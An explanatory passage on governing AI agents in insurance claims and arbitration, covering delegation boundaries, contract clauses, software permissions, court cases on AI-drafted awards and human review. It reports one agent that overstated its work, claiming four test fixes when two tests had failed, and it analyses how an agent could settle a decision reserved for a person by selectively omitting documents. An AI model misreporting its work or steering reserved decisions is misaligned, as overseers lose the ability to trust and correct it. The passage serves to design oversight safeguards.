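*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) offers a written method for deciding whether to use an AI agent at all. A team must state in advance how large an improvement would justify the agent. In the paper's hospital example, the agent has to cut discharge delays or medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. Some features rule an agent out whatever its advantages, including irreversible or high-stakes actions and outcomes that nobody can verify. The method then sorts an agent's actions into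 those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. Arora and colleagues developed the method with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it in the field.

The insurer and the claims company can adapt it by asking these questions about each decision, in order:

1. Could a mistake do serious harm that nobody can undo, or that nobody would notice? If so, reserve the decision.
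2. Would the companies want a person to decide even if the agent made no mistakes? If so, reserve it and record why.
3. Does a mistake cost more, counting everyone's losses, than the review threshold for that type of decision? If so, reserve it until the error rates change.
4. Otherwise, delegate it, with a limit on the amount and a regular random sample.

With the invented figures, and leaving aside what the law requires, a reasonable first division would be as follows.

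| Step | Who decides at first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | The agent | Mistakes are cheap and easy to correct |
| 2. Document check | The agent, with a monthly sample | One mistake may repeat across hundreds of claims |
| 3. Coverage | The agent if the claim is covered, a person if not | A finding of no cover leads to refusal |
| 4. Amount | The agent for full payment up to $3,000, a person otherwise | A larger overpayment is worth a review, and the policyholder bears a reduction |
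| 5. Fraud referral | The agent if payment continues, a person if it stops | An honest policyholder may wait months |
| 6. Refusal | A person | The harm may be permanent, and somebody should answer for it |
| 7. Settlement | The agent for full payment up to $3,000, a person otherwise | The same as for the amount |

The $3,000 limit comes from the first row of the review table, because a mistaken payment cannot cost more than the amount paid. If the agent's error rate fell to 1.2% and the reviewed rate stayed at 1%, the limit would rise to $15,000 by the same reasoning, but a person would still make any refusals.

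## Writing the boundary in contract clauses and software permissions

The two companies now have to write their division of decisions into both the contract and the software permissions. An arbitrator can use the contract clauses to judge after a dispute whether the agent went too far, while the permissions can stop the agent before it acts. A clause can use a word such as "reasonable", but a limit in a payment system has to be a number.

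### Lists and what they leave out

The contract can list what the agent may do or what it may not do. The choice matters when the agent gains an ability that nobody mentioned, such as phoning builders to bargain over repairs. With a list of permitted tasks, the agent can't make the calls until the companies add them to the list, whereas a list of forbidden tasks lets it start the same day. A permitted list is safer for an agent whose model changes every few months, although it will delay some harmless improvements. A forbidden list takes less negotiating and would be enough for software that only reformats documents.

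Courts tend to read lists narrowly. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) describes the maxim *expressio unius*, under which naming some members of a class excludes the rest. In 1938 a Virginia court held that "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" did not include turkeys. If the contract forbids the agent to refuse claims "by letter or email", the claims company could argue that the agent may refuse them by phone.

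Courts often limit general words to things that resemble the examples beside them. One lease let the landlord end it "for good cause" and gave examples such as unpaid rent and serious damage. An appeals court decided that keeping a dog was not good cause. The phrase "including but not limited to" reduces the risk of such a narrow reading.

The companies must also choose between naming tools and naming functions. A product name and version number are easy to check, but a supplier can add abilities under the same name. If the supplier retires the version, the agent has no permitted model until the companies sign an amendment. A function such as "reading invoices" still applies when the model changes, but the companies may disagree about what it covers. It seems best to define the permission by function and record the tested version in a schedule, so that both companies can tell when the model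 has changed.

### Paying at drafting or in a dispute

Thomas (2025) calls a contract term vague to the extent that whoever interprets it must supply its content. Legal writers call precise terms *rules*, such as "pay claims of up to $3,000", and vague ones *standards*, such as "pay straightforward claims".

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards in law. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for people deciding how to act and for judges applying them to past conduct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a payment rule costs $20,000 to negotiate and 10 cents to apply to each claim, while a standard costs $1,000 to negotiate and $2 to apply. The total costs are equal at 10,000 claims, which a workflow handling at least 10,000 claims a month would reach within a month, but one handling ten a year would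 take a thousand years to reach.

Scott and Triantis make a similar comparison for contracts. A precise term costs more to draft, because the parties must choose in advance which facts will count as performance. A vague term leaves that choice to a court, and the parties pay for it only if a dispute arises and they do not settle. The court has hindsight, but the parties know their own business better. A vague term is therefore most attractive when the best test of performance depends on events that have not happened yet.

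A court that makes mistakes can still enforce such a term well enough. In one of Scott and Triantis's examples, a better veneer adds $400 to a product's value for the buyer and $200 to the seller's costs, and the contract sets damages of $400. If the seller cheats, the court has a 75% chance of catching her, so she expects to pay $300. If she performs, the court has a less than 25% chance of wrongly finding against her, so she expects to pay less than $100. Cheating therefore saves her $200 but raises her expected damages by more than $200. The parties together spend $100 on evidence, less than the $200 they gain from the better product. By the same reasoning, a duty to investigate claims "adequately" may be worth including even if arbitrators sometimes misjudge it.

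Vague terms are also harder to game. Baseball teams seldom pay a player for each home run, because he would then try for one when the team needed something else. Similarly, if the insurer pays a bonus for closing 95% of claims within five days, the claims company may tune its agent to settle difficult claims too quickly. If the contract instead requires the company to "handle claims promptly and fairly", it cannot know which measure a tribunal will use, so its safest course is to do the work well.

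A precise measure can also stop tracking what it was chosen to measure. Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for crude oil. After government regulation in the 1970s, the published price no longer followed the market, and the court declined to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that adding the words "any other appropriate index" would have let the court choose one. A payment limit tied to the agent's score on a named test would need similar words.

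In *Rational Contract Design*, Thomas objects that this kind of theory ignores how people negotiate, since each side withholds information and considers its own costs rather than the joint total. The claims company may welcome a vague clause because it saves drafting time now, while the insurer expects to bear most of the cost of a later dispute. Thomas also thinks that nobody can do a full cost-benefit analysis of contract terms, and offers a decision tree instead.

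The two companies could choose between a rule and a standard by asking who will apply the term, and when. Scott and Triantis assume that a person performs the contract and fears what a court may decide. If the companies put "pay straightforward claims" into the agent's instructions, the agent interprets the phrase 10,000 times a month, and a tribunal may review one of those decisions two years later. Terms that software applies should therefore be rules wherever possible. Standards suit the claims company's duties better, because the company can read a contract and has money to lose.

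### The arbitration templates

The *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)*, from the professional body the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), includes a template agreement for the parties and a template order for the tribunal on using AI.

Clause 4 of the agreement lets the parties, their representatives and their experts use AI. Clause 5 limits them to permitted tools, which the parties can define in four ways: listing them, describing their characteristics, excluding named tools, or excluding tools with certain characteristics. Clause 6 limits the purposes, with suggestions in square brackets that include research, document review and language improvement. Each use must satisfy both clauses, so a permitted research tool may not be used to draft a witness statement unless the parties add drafting to the listed purposes.

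Clause 7 requires the parties to disclose the tool, its version and its intended use, make reasonable efforts to understand its biases, verify its output, protect confidential information and not use AI to mislead anyone. Clause 8 allows the tribunal to investigate and to require a party to disclose its prompts and help reproduce an output.

Clause 9 protects private use that does not interfere with the proceedings and that the local courts would generally allow, which is hard to reconcile with clause 6. For example, clause 6 seems to forbid a lawyer from privately asking an unlisted tool to suggest arguments and then rewriting the best one by hand, but clause 9 seems to protect this. Clause 9 also refers to "this procedural order", although the document is an agreement, so anyone who copies the template should correct the wording.

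The arbitrators have much more freedom than the parties. Under clause 10, they may use any AI tool they think appropriate, but they must disclose it beforehand, analyse the facts, law and evidence independently, and verify any output they rely on. They may not delegate decisions. The template thus uses lists for the parties and mostly standards for the tribunal.

Clause 11 complicates this freedom by making Ciarb's guideline prevail wherever it conflicts with the parties' agreement. Paragraph 8.2 of the guideline says arbitrators "should avoid" delegating tasks such as legal research and analysis to AI if this "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Any useful research could influence a decision, so the guideline may remove much of the freedom in clause 10. A tribunal could reply that "should avoid" is only advice and that using a tool is not delegating to it. Parties would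 do better to make their own agreement prevail.

The short version of the template order only directs that everyone "shall be guided by" the guideline. The long version defines "High Risk AI Use" as any use that risks breaching confidentiality, compromising data, materially undermining the procedure, or exerting "a non-human influence on the award". A participant who uses AI in this way must promptly disclose the tool and what it did, identify any passages that generative AI drafted, and certify that no confidential information reached an unauthorised party. If the use relates to a party's submission, the other side has seven days to comment, and a reply may follow within another seven days.

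The tribunal must give notice before any high-risk use of its own. The parties have 14 days to comment and can ask for a hearing. After that, the tribunal has 14 days to issue a decision, and it may not go ahead until it has issued that decision.

After the definition, the order has the words "High Risk AI uses include" and a blank space for a list. A later paragraph exempts certain uses by the tribunal from the high-risk class, and that list is also blank. Deciding what to put in these lists is the hardest part of the agreement. An AI-generated chronology could influence an award, so it is arguably high-risk unless the second list exempts it. A tribunal that filled in neither list might have to consult the parties for weeks before using such a chronology.

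The insurer and the claims company could fill in their blanks in an afternoon by listing the decisions they have already reserved for people as high-risk and the tasks they have delegated as exempt. Ciarb may have had good reason not to fill in the blanks for every kind of dispute.

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center published the first edition of its guidelines on 30 April 2024. SVAMC (2024) describes them as best practices for everyone in an arbitration, within a "principled framework" meant to cover current and future uses of AI. Ciarb's short order takes a similar approach. Principles go out of date more slowly than lists of tools. In the insurance contract, they could serve as a preamble, which courts use to work out a contract's purpose, but they couldn't be used to set the agent's payment permissions.

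### Three tiers and a tool that spans two of them

Wolters Kluwer's article on the ICC rules proposes a way to fill such lists. It starts from the ICC's rules for tribunal secretaries and sorts AI output into three tiers.

- Mechanical work finds or converts material. Examples are search, translation, transcription and checking that a citation exists. It needs no disclosure.
- Generative-assistive work composes new text, such as a summary, a chronology or a legal memorandum. The tribunal must disclose it, verify every output against the source and review the material personally.
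- Decisional work weighs evidence, evaluates arguments or produces the reasons for the award. The tribunal may not give it to AI.

The line between the first two tiers depends on whether the output contains statements that could "migrate" into the award. The test applies to each output, not to the tool, so it can handle software that produces both kinds. Suppose an arbitrator asks a research tool whether an insurer owes interest on a late payment, and it returns links to five judgments and a paragraph concluding that interest is due. The links are mechanical, but the paragraph is generative, so she must disclose it, check it against the judgments and reach her own view. If she adopts its conclusion as her reasoning without taking these steps, the tool has done decisional work.

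The test works less well for what the tool leaves out. If 300 judgments mention late payment and the tool returns five, somebody or something has chosen which five. Although a missing judgment cannot end up in the award, its absence may decide the case. Translation also fits poorly in the mechanical tier, because a translator composes every sentence. A tool that translates "may pay" as "must pay" has produced a false statement that could go straight into the award.

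Asking Ciarb's question, whether a use could influence a decision, would catch both mistakes but also almost everything else. A workable compromise is to treat selection and translation as generative whenever the outcome could depend on them. In the insurance case, fetching the policy is mechanical, summarising the file is generative and refusing the claim is decisional. Choosing the six most relevant documents out of forty before a refusal needs the same checks as a summary, even though it looks mechanical.

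### From clauses to permissions

Software has to settle whether this agent may take this action now. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a *delegation envelope* as the set of actions that an institution has authorised in advance. An action belongs to the envelope only if it passes four tests:

- Meaning: the action is what the user asked for.
- Evidence: it rests on sources that the institution accepts.
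- Method: the agent has followed a permitted procedure.
- Authority: the agent's role allows it to take the action.

Under the formula, an action must pass all four tests of meaning, evidence, method and authority to fall inside the envelope. The agent acts when an action is inside the envelope, asks when it is at the edge, and passes the matter to a person or does nothing when it is outside.

Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It can act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. It can hold a fare and draft a notification, and it asks about an increase close to the limit. But in their sample code, the agent accepts any fare increase up to $200 and escalates anything higher, so anyone who wants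 it to ask near the limit has to choose the amount at which it starts asking.

The same tests would apply to an $1,800 payment for a burst pipe. The agent must be paying the right claim, relying on a genuine invoice and the current policy, paying only after the fraud check, and staying within its limit. Some of these facts are uncertain, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version based on probability, in which more serious actions need a higher chance of passing all four tests. If the agent is 98% sure of each test and the tests are independent, it is only about 92% sure of all four. That might be enough to request a missing photograph but not to send money. The calculation is reliable only if the agent estimates its own certainty accurately. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

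Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe more specific kinds of permission. At one extreme is full delegation, where an agent can do whatever the person behind it can do. The narrower kinds, which companies can combine, would look like this in the insurance case:

| Kind of delegation | Example |
|---|---|
| Scoped: only some records or actions | The agent can open property claims but not health claims |
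| Conditional: only in certain circumstances | It can pay only after the fraud check has finished |
| Temporal: only for a set time | It loses access to a file 30 days after the claim closes |
| Depth-bounded: only so many handovers | It cannot pass work to another agent |
| Group: only with several approvals | A payment above $50,000 needs two employees |

A depth limit of zero would remove the kind of doubt that Fort Bend County's contract leaves, at least for handovers between agents.

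Ibrahim and Li prefer to limit the records and systems an agent can reach, since no list of actions can be complete. In their framework, an agent can open a record only if somebody with access to it has delegated that access, directly or through another agent, and the agent is working in an area that includes the record. For example, if Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour, the agent automatically loses access to his folder when the hour ends.

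Limits on records do not control everything an agent does with them. An agent that can read a claim file and send ordinary email can refuse a claim without opening anything forbidden. The insurer should therefore restrict outgoing channels as well, for example by letting the agent send only fixed templates and withholding the refusal template. Ibrahim and Li's formal proofs and measurements of the computing time their framework adds show that software can enforce such limits, but not that companies will choose good ones.

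Access rules also don't specify when the agent should stop or what it may remember. The *Agentic Delegation Policy* that Arora and colleagues propose covers these matters in six parts: purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance, and evolution. In their hospital example, the system may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but may never sign a discharge order or send the instructions to the patient. It stops if chart data is still missing after two hours, and it deletes the patient's details when the episode of care ends. If the agents that handle medication and insurance disagree, a clinician resolves the conflict. Before the hospital uses a new model, the model must pass tests of these limits as well as of its accuracy.

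Arora and colleagues chose the word "policy" because a specification cannot enforce obligations between organisations. The insurer needs both a policy and a contract. If the policy stops the agent from sending refusals but the contract does not require this setting, the claims company could change it without breaching the contract.

### An experiment on explicit contracts

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) tested whether spelling out an AI agent's task and authority helps. The experiment used a small program of about 600 lines, with deliberately planted bugs and gaps in the documentation and tests. Agents running on two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, worked on ten tasks, such as repairing a failed test or updating instructions.

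Some agents received an ordinary request of the kind a competent colleague would write. Others received the same information as a contract that listed the objective, the files they could change, forbidden actions, and the evidence they had to return. The 64 runs included 30 matched pairs and four further runs that added a fixed template for the evidence. Hidden tests checked the work, and three AI reviewers scored every result without knowing which kind of instruction the agent had received.

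All 64 runs passed the hidden tests, and no agent in any group changed a file outside its task. The contracts therefore had no errors to prevent. They did make the work easier to review:

| Measure | Ordinary request | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of evidence, out of 5 | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Ambiguity, from 1 (best) to 5 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Reports listing changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Reports stating known limitations | 0% | 80% |
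| Average time per run | 32.7 seconds | 45.2 seconds |

The evidence score rose in 22 of the 30 pairs and fell in none. Contracts used 13% more tokens, the units of text that models process. No agent described remaining risks until the fixed template required it, and then all four did. One agent with an ordinary request reported fixing four failing tests when only two had been failing, and two of the three reviewers noticed.

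The contracts required much of the evidence that the reviewers then rewarded, so part of the gain follows from the design. A one-line request for the same evidence might have achieved nearly as much without any statement of authority. The reviewers were also models from the same family as the agents, and Schmalbach considers repeating the study with human reviewers the most important next step. The benefit was larger for the weaker model, so it may shrink as models improve.

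The experiment gives the insurer a reason to ask for specific evidence with each proposed refusal, since an agent may not provide it unasked. The experiment cannot show whether an explicit boundary would stop an agent that would otherwise cross it, because none of these agents tried to.

### Staying within every limit and still crossing the boundary

An agent can also cross a boundary through a series of actions that are each allowed. Suppose the contract lets it "make any payment of up to $3,000 that meets a request in full". A leak causes $10,000 of damage, and the policyholder sends four invoices of $2,500 each, for the floor, the plaster, the wiring and the furniture. The agent pays each in full, and nobody at the insurer reviews the $10,000 total. This can happen without any bad intent, since tradesmen often send separate bills.

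A per-claim limit would stop the software from paying a $10,000 claim as four $2,500 invoices without human review, but a policyholder could get around it by opening four claims. A limit for each event at the property is better, provided the running total includes pending payments. If all four invoices arrive together and the system counts only completed payments, each check will return a total of zero and the system will approve all four. The system should also compare the limit with the total amount claimed, so that a person sees a $10,000 claim before the first $2,500 is paid.

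Tasks can accumulate in the same way. Suppose an agent is allowed to select documents, summarise them and recommend an outcome, but only a human reviewer can refuse a claim. A policyholder claims for water damage, and her file contains forty documents. The agent selects six, writes a 200-word summary and recommends refusal because the policy excludes gradual leaks. The six don't include a plumber's report that the pipe burst in a single night. The reviewer reads the summary, finds it convincing and refuses the claim. Each step was within the agent's permissions, but together they settled a decision reserved for the reviewer.

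Armesto and Kolb state that an institution may forbid a sequence of actions even if the agent may take each one. Their example is a company that lets an employee draft a payment instruction or approve a payment, but not do both in one workflow. Software that checks one action at a time cannot enforce such a rule, so the permission system also needs a record of what has already happened in the case. Arora and colleagues similarly recommend forbidding conflicting combinations of tools and requiring a check by a person or fixed program logic before any action that changes something outside the agent.

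The insurer could split the work between two agents, one to select documents and another to recommend an outcome. That would help little if both ran on the same model, or if the second received only the six documents. If the insurer banned recommendations, the agent would still select and summarize the documents. Giving the reviewer a way to find what the agent left out is more useful.

### A clause for both problems

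The companies could adopt the following wording. Schedule A would list the delegated tasks, such as intake and the document check.

> 1. The Agent may carry out only the tasks in Schedule A, using only the records, accounts and message channels listed there. It may not pass a task to another agent.
> 2. The Agent may pay without a person's approval only if it pays the full amount claimed and the Event Total is $3,000 or less.
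> 3. The Event Total is the larger of (a) the total claimed and (b) the total paid, approved or awaiting payment, for one event at one insured property, across all claim numbers and payees. If the Agent cannot tell whether two losses come from one event, it must ask a person before paying.
> 4. Only a person named by the Insurer may refuse a claim, pay less than the amount claimed, or stop payment on suspicion of fraud.
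> 5. The Agent may select documents, summarise them or recommend an outcome for a decision under paragraph 4 only if the person deciding (a) has the whole file and a list of the documents that the summary omits, with reasons, and (b) records a provisional decision before the software displays any recommendation.
> 6. The Claims Company must not use any combination of permitted tasks, including those in paragraph 5, to make in substance a decision that paragraph 4 reserves for a named person.

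Most of this wording translates into software settings.

| Paragraph | Software setting | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's login opens only the listed records and channels | Approve additions to the schedule |
| 2 and 3 | The payment system adds up the Event Total, including waiting payments, and blocks anything above $3,000 | Decide whether doubtful losses belong together |
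| 4 | Only the named employees' logins can issue a refusal, a reduced payment or a fraud hold | Make the decision |
| 5 | The screen hides the recommendation until the reviewer saves a provisional decision | Read the file and question the omissions |
| 6 | None | Judge the process as a whole, if necessary in arbitration |

If the policyholder files a single $10,000 claim, a person reviews it before the insurer pays anything. If she instead files four separate claims of $2,500 over a month, the agent pays the first, and the second raises the Event Total to $5,000 and goes to a person. The insurer can therefore make only one payment without review. Some unrelated losses will also go to a person because the agent cannot tell them from related ones. At $30 a review, 100 such cases a month would cost $3,000.

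In the water damage case, the plumber's report would appear on the list of omitted documents. The agent might give a bad reason for leaving it out, such as "duplicate of invoice", but the reviewer could open the report and see the mistake. If reading each list takes three minutes, 800 refusals would add 40 hours a month to the 200 already planned.

Paragraph 6 is deliberately a standard. The companies could replace it with a rule that reviewers must reject at least 5% of the agent's proposed refusals, which an arbitrator could check in minutes. But the claims company could meet that target by adding about forty obviously wrong refusals to the queue each month. Under the standard, the company cannot know whether a tribunal would look at rejection rates, reading times, the omitted documents or something else. This uncertainty also means that the insurer may have to argue about all of them.

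## Checking that a person really makes the reserved decisions

Under the clause the two companies have drafted, only a person named by the insurer can refuse a claim, and the software enforces this by requiring her login. The login proves that she pressed the button to refuse the claim, but not that she considered it first, as the policyholder expects.

### Why the better-informed side tends to decide

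The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). In the paper's model, a principal and an agent must choose one of several projects that look alike at first, and at least one would do each of them serious harm. Each can try to find out what the projects are worth. If the principal succeeds, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent succeeds, she sensibly rubber-stamps his proposal, because choosing blindly could leave her with a harmful project.

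Let E be the chance that the principal becomes informed and e the chance that the agent does. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

She gains B(1 − eα) per unit increase in E, so the better informed and better aligned the agent is, the less she gains from studying the matter herself.

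The following figures are invented to show the size of the effect. Suppose B is 100 and the cost of effort is 12.5E². The principal then does best by setting E to 4(1 − eα).

| Situation | e | α | Principal studies the matter | Agent's proposal decides | Average value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 58% | 40% | 94 |
| Better agent | 0.99 | 0.95 | 24% | 75% | 95 |
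| First agent, effort costs twice as much | 0.95 | 0.90 | 29% | 67% | 90 |

With the better agent, the principal reads far less and outcomes still improve slightly. That is fine for a decision the companies reserved only for accuracy. But if they reserved refusals so that somebody would answer for them, that purpose is mostly lost, because the agent now settles three quarters of them. The last row represents overload. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal with authority over too many matters, who has little time to learn about each one and so approves many poor projects.

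The principal can investigate while the agent works or wait for his report. Waiting usually saves her effort, but she may then have to accept the proposal for lack of time. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of company directors and outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the documents arrive. An insurer's employee who first opens a file when she receives the agent's draft refusal is in much the same position.

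The model also gives a reason to leave the principal overloaded. An agent who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so he shows more initiative when she loses some control. This seems a poor reason to give the insurer's reviewers too little time, since software doesn't get discouraged when people overrule it. The claims company might invest less in an agent whose proposals are often rejected, but the insurer can address that by paying for the investment or requiring specific evidence with each proposal.

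### An award that rested on invented authorities

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), decided on 22 April, the Quebec Superior Court had to decide what follows when an arbitrator signs reasons he apparently did not check. Centre de Santé Osman, a private provider of adult care, had signed two agreements with a public health body in August 2019. Its first resident arrived in July 2022, and it sought about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for the period in between.

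The health body refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November. Osman's agreement allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, sent one in August 2024. The parties chose an arbitrator from a list of ten names. He held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to set the award aside on two grounds. They argued first that a 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for such claims. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a legal error would not have been enough to annul the award, and because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract.

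The second ground concerned the arbitrator's sources. To support his view of the deadline, he had cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The references for the three decisions led to unrelated cases, and the legal publisher SOQUIJ confirmed that the award did not exist. A similar reference led to a real case about a 30-day limit, but that limit came from the Labour Code, not a contract. The arbitrator's own reasoning relied only on these five sources. His other citations appeared where he summarised the parties' arguments.

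Quebec's code does not list the use of AI as a reason to annul an award, so the judge relied on a failure to follow the agreed procedure. Parties who choose an arbitrator can expect him to decide the case and write the reasons himself. The judge asked whether the breach was significant, whether it undermined the integrity of the arbitration and how far it affected the award. The health body objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. The judge replied that civil cases require proof only on a balance of probabilities, and concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

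Under the Quebec Superior Court's ruling, arbitrators who remain responsible for the drafting may still use research assistants, clerks, translation and notes that lawyers prepare. The judge also said that an award might be upheld even if it contained a wrong reference or AI played a minor part in it.

One weakness in the judge's reasoning is that invented citations prove only that the arbitrator did not check his sources. He could have made up his mind at the hearing and then asked software for authorities to support his decision. Given the Court of Appeal's decision on the 120-day notice, a careful arbitrator might also have dismissed the claim. The judge thought it was enough that a party could reasonably believe a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider. If someone signs an AI draft without verifying its central reasons, a court may treat that as a failure to decide.

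Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. Courts elsewhere could follow the decision, because the Quebec ground closely resembles provisions in the New York Convention and the UNCITRAL Model Law. Most, however, require a serious defect or a link between the defect and the result. US courts may be less willing. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to set aside an award there, because courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

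### Suspicion without a false citation

The arbitrator in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (US District Court for the Southern District of California, 2025) left no such trail. John LaPaglia, a video game buyer, had claimed about $3,300 in overcharges on Valve's Steam platform. The arbitrator heard his claim together with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025. LaPaglia then asked the court to annul the award, alleging among other things that the arbitrator had left it to AI.

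LaPaglia's evidence was mainly oddities, apart from ChatGPT's opinion that AI had probably written one passage. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprints the arguments in *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025). The award attributed "horror elements" to the game platform Roblox, although LaPaglia called it a children's game that has none and nobody had mentioned any in the arbitration. LaPaglia also argued from the timing, since the arbitrator issued 29 pages just 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and shortly before a trip, in a case with ten days of hearings and a 2,000-page transcript.

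According to Reynolds in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, Valve answered that people also write awkwardly and get facts wrong. Valve added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for AI-fabricated citations. LaPaglia's petition also attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

On 9 December 2025 the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition without ruling on the AI question. The petition raised no issue of federal law, and LaPaglia had not shown that more than $75,000 was at stake, as federal courts require in this kind of dispute between citizens of different states. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June.

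Even a court with jurisdiction would have had little evidence of who decided the case. If a detection tool flags 90% of AI-written passages and 20% of human ones, and AI drafted 30% of the passages it checks, a flagged passage has a 66% chance of coming from AI. Even a correct flag wouldn't show who chose the winner. Deliberations are also confidential, so the losing side rarely sees notes or earlier drafts. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as hallucinations.

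Records make it easier to check whether a person made a decision. In the Quebec case, the health body cited earlier rulings about Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays visa applications to Canadian immigration officers. Visa applicants had complained about the software and lost because the evidence showed that officers had made the decisions. The insurer and the claims company can create similar evidence by agreeing what the software will record before any dispute arises.

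### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Here the parties know from the start that AI will draft the award. The system became available in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone, and both must agree to use it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), its developers trained it on past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the process:

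1. Each party submits a position statement, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The system summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. It produces an account of the case, the positions, the main issues and a timeline. The parties comment on these for the human arbitrator.
4. It summarises the key issues, which the arbitrator reviews and edits.
5. It analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
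6. It drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and signs.

The parties can catch a misread invoice in step 2, but they never see the analysis in step 5 or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch bad reasoning before the award is final. She has three chances to do so, which is better than a single signature at the end because a correction to the issues in step 4 affects everything that follows. But at each stage, the system frames the question before she considers it.

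The association itself estimates the savings at 35–45% of the cost and 20–25% of the time. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published three weeks before the launch, attributes very similar figures to "early testing". The association also gave Bloomberg Government a different estimate of the time saved. It said cases would fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be a cut of 40–50% if the ends of the two ranges correspond.

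None of these accounts gives the share of drafts that arbitrators change, and neither does the American Arbitration Association's longer explanation of the human role, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026). A party deciding whether to opt in would find that number more useful than the savings. Arbitrators' review would clearly matter if it altered the outcome in one case in ten. If they never altered the outcome, either the drafts are excellent or nobody is reading them closely. The association could find out which by having a second arbitrator decide some cases without the draft.

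In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin describes testing the system with other construction lawyers during 2025 and says the care its developers took turned his scepticism into trust. The model of formal and real authority predicts that an arbitrator who has seen fifty sound drafts will expect to gain less from studying the fifty-first. But Pipkin's account appears on the association's own website and concerns trust, not how thoroughly anyone reads the drafts. The association's survey of arbitration professionals, which found more trust among regular users, has the same limit.

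### What a reviewer can add

Checking can take far less time than drafting. The Quebec arbitrator could have caught the invented authorities by looking up five references, probably in under half an hour, and saved the parties a court case. Aghion and Tirole call information *hard* if the other side can verify it without effort, and *soft* if it can only serve as a suggestion. A case reference is close to hard information. An agent's statement that a policy excludes gradual leaks is too, if the reviewer has the policy open. The agent's conclusion that a policyholder's story "seems unreliable" is soft, and a reviewer given only that conclusion can do little except accept or ignore it.

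A reviewer can also find out things the agent doesn't know by telephoning the policyholder or asking the plumber what he saw. And she may change her mind when she has to explain her decision. The Quebec Superior Court quotes an earlier judgment's observation that people often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it.

The case against review is strongest when the reviewer sees only what the agent has selected, because her approval then adds only a name and a delay. Asking the same system to reconsider may not help much either. In experiments with simulated business decisions, *Behavioural feasible set* compared versions of an open-weight model before and after its developer trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change, and leading commercial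 models were at least as rigid. A reviewer who tests a refusal by putting the policyholder's side to the agent could get the same answer and mistake it for confirmation.

So the insurer benefits most from a reviewer who works from the original documents, can contact people and has to give reasons, all of which takes time.

### From 34 minutes to three

Suppose the insurer has six reviewers, each with 140 hours a month for reserved decisions, and starts with 1,500 such decisions a month. These figures are invented, and the volume is lower than the 2,300 in the earlier staffing example. The team's 840 hours allow about 34 minutes per claim. That is enough time for a reviewer to read the policy and the main documents, call the policyholder if something looks odd, and write a proper reason.

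The insurer then buys a competitor and sends its claims through the same process. The reserved decisions rise to 15,000 a month, but the team stays the same size. Each claim now gets 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Reading the agent's list of omitted documents takes three minutes, which leaves 22 seconds for the claim itself.

Nobody has broken a specific term, because the clause sets no minimum time for a review. The insurer could accuse the claims company of making the decisions in substance, which the clause's last paragraph forbids, but the claims company would answer that the insurer chose how many reviewers to employ. The insurer also has little reason to complain, because it saves on salaries and spends less on wrongful refusals than it would on paying the claims.

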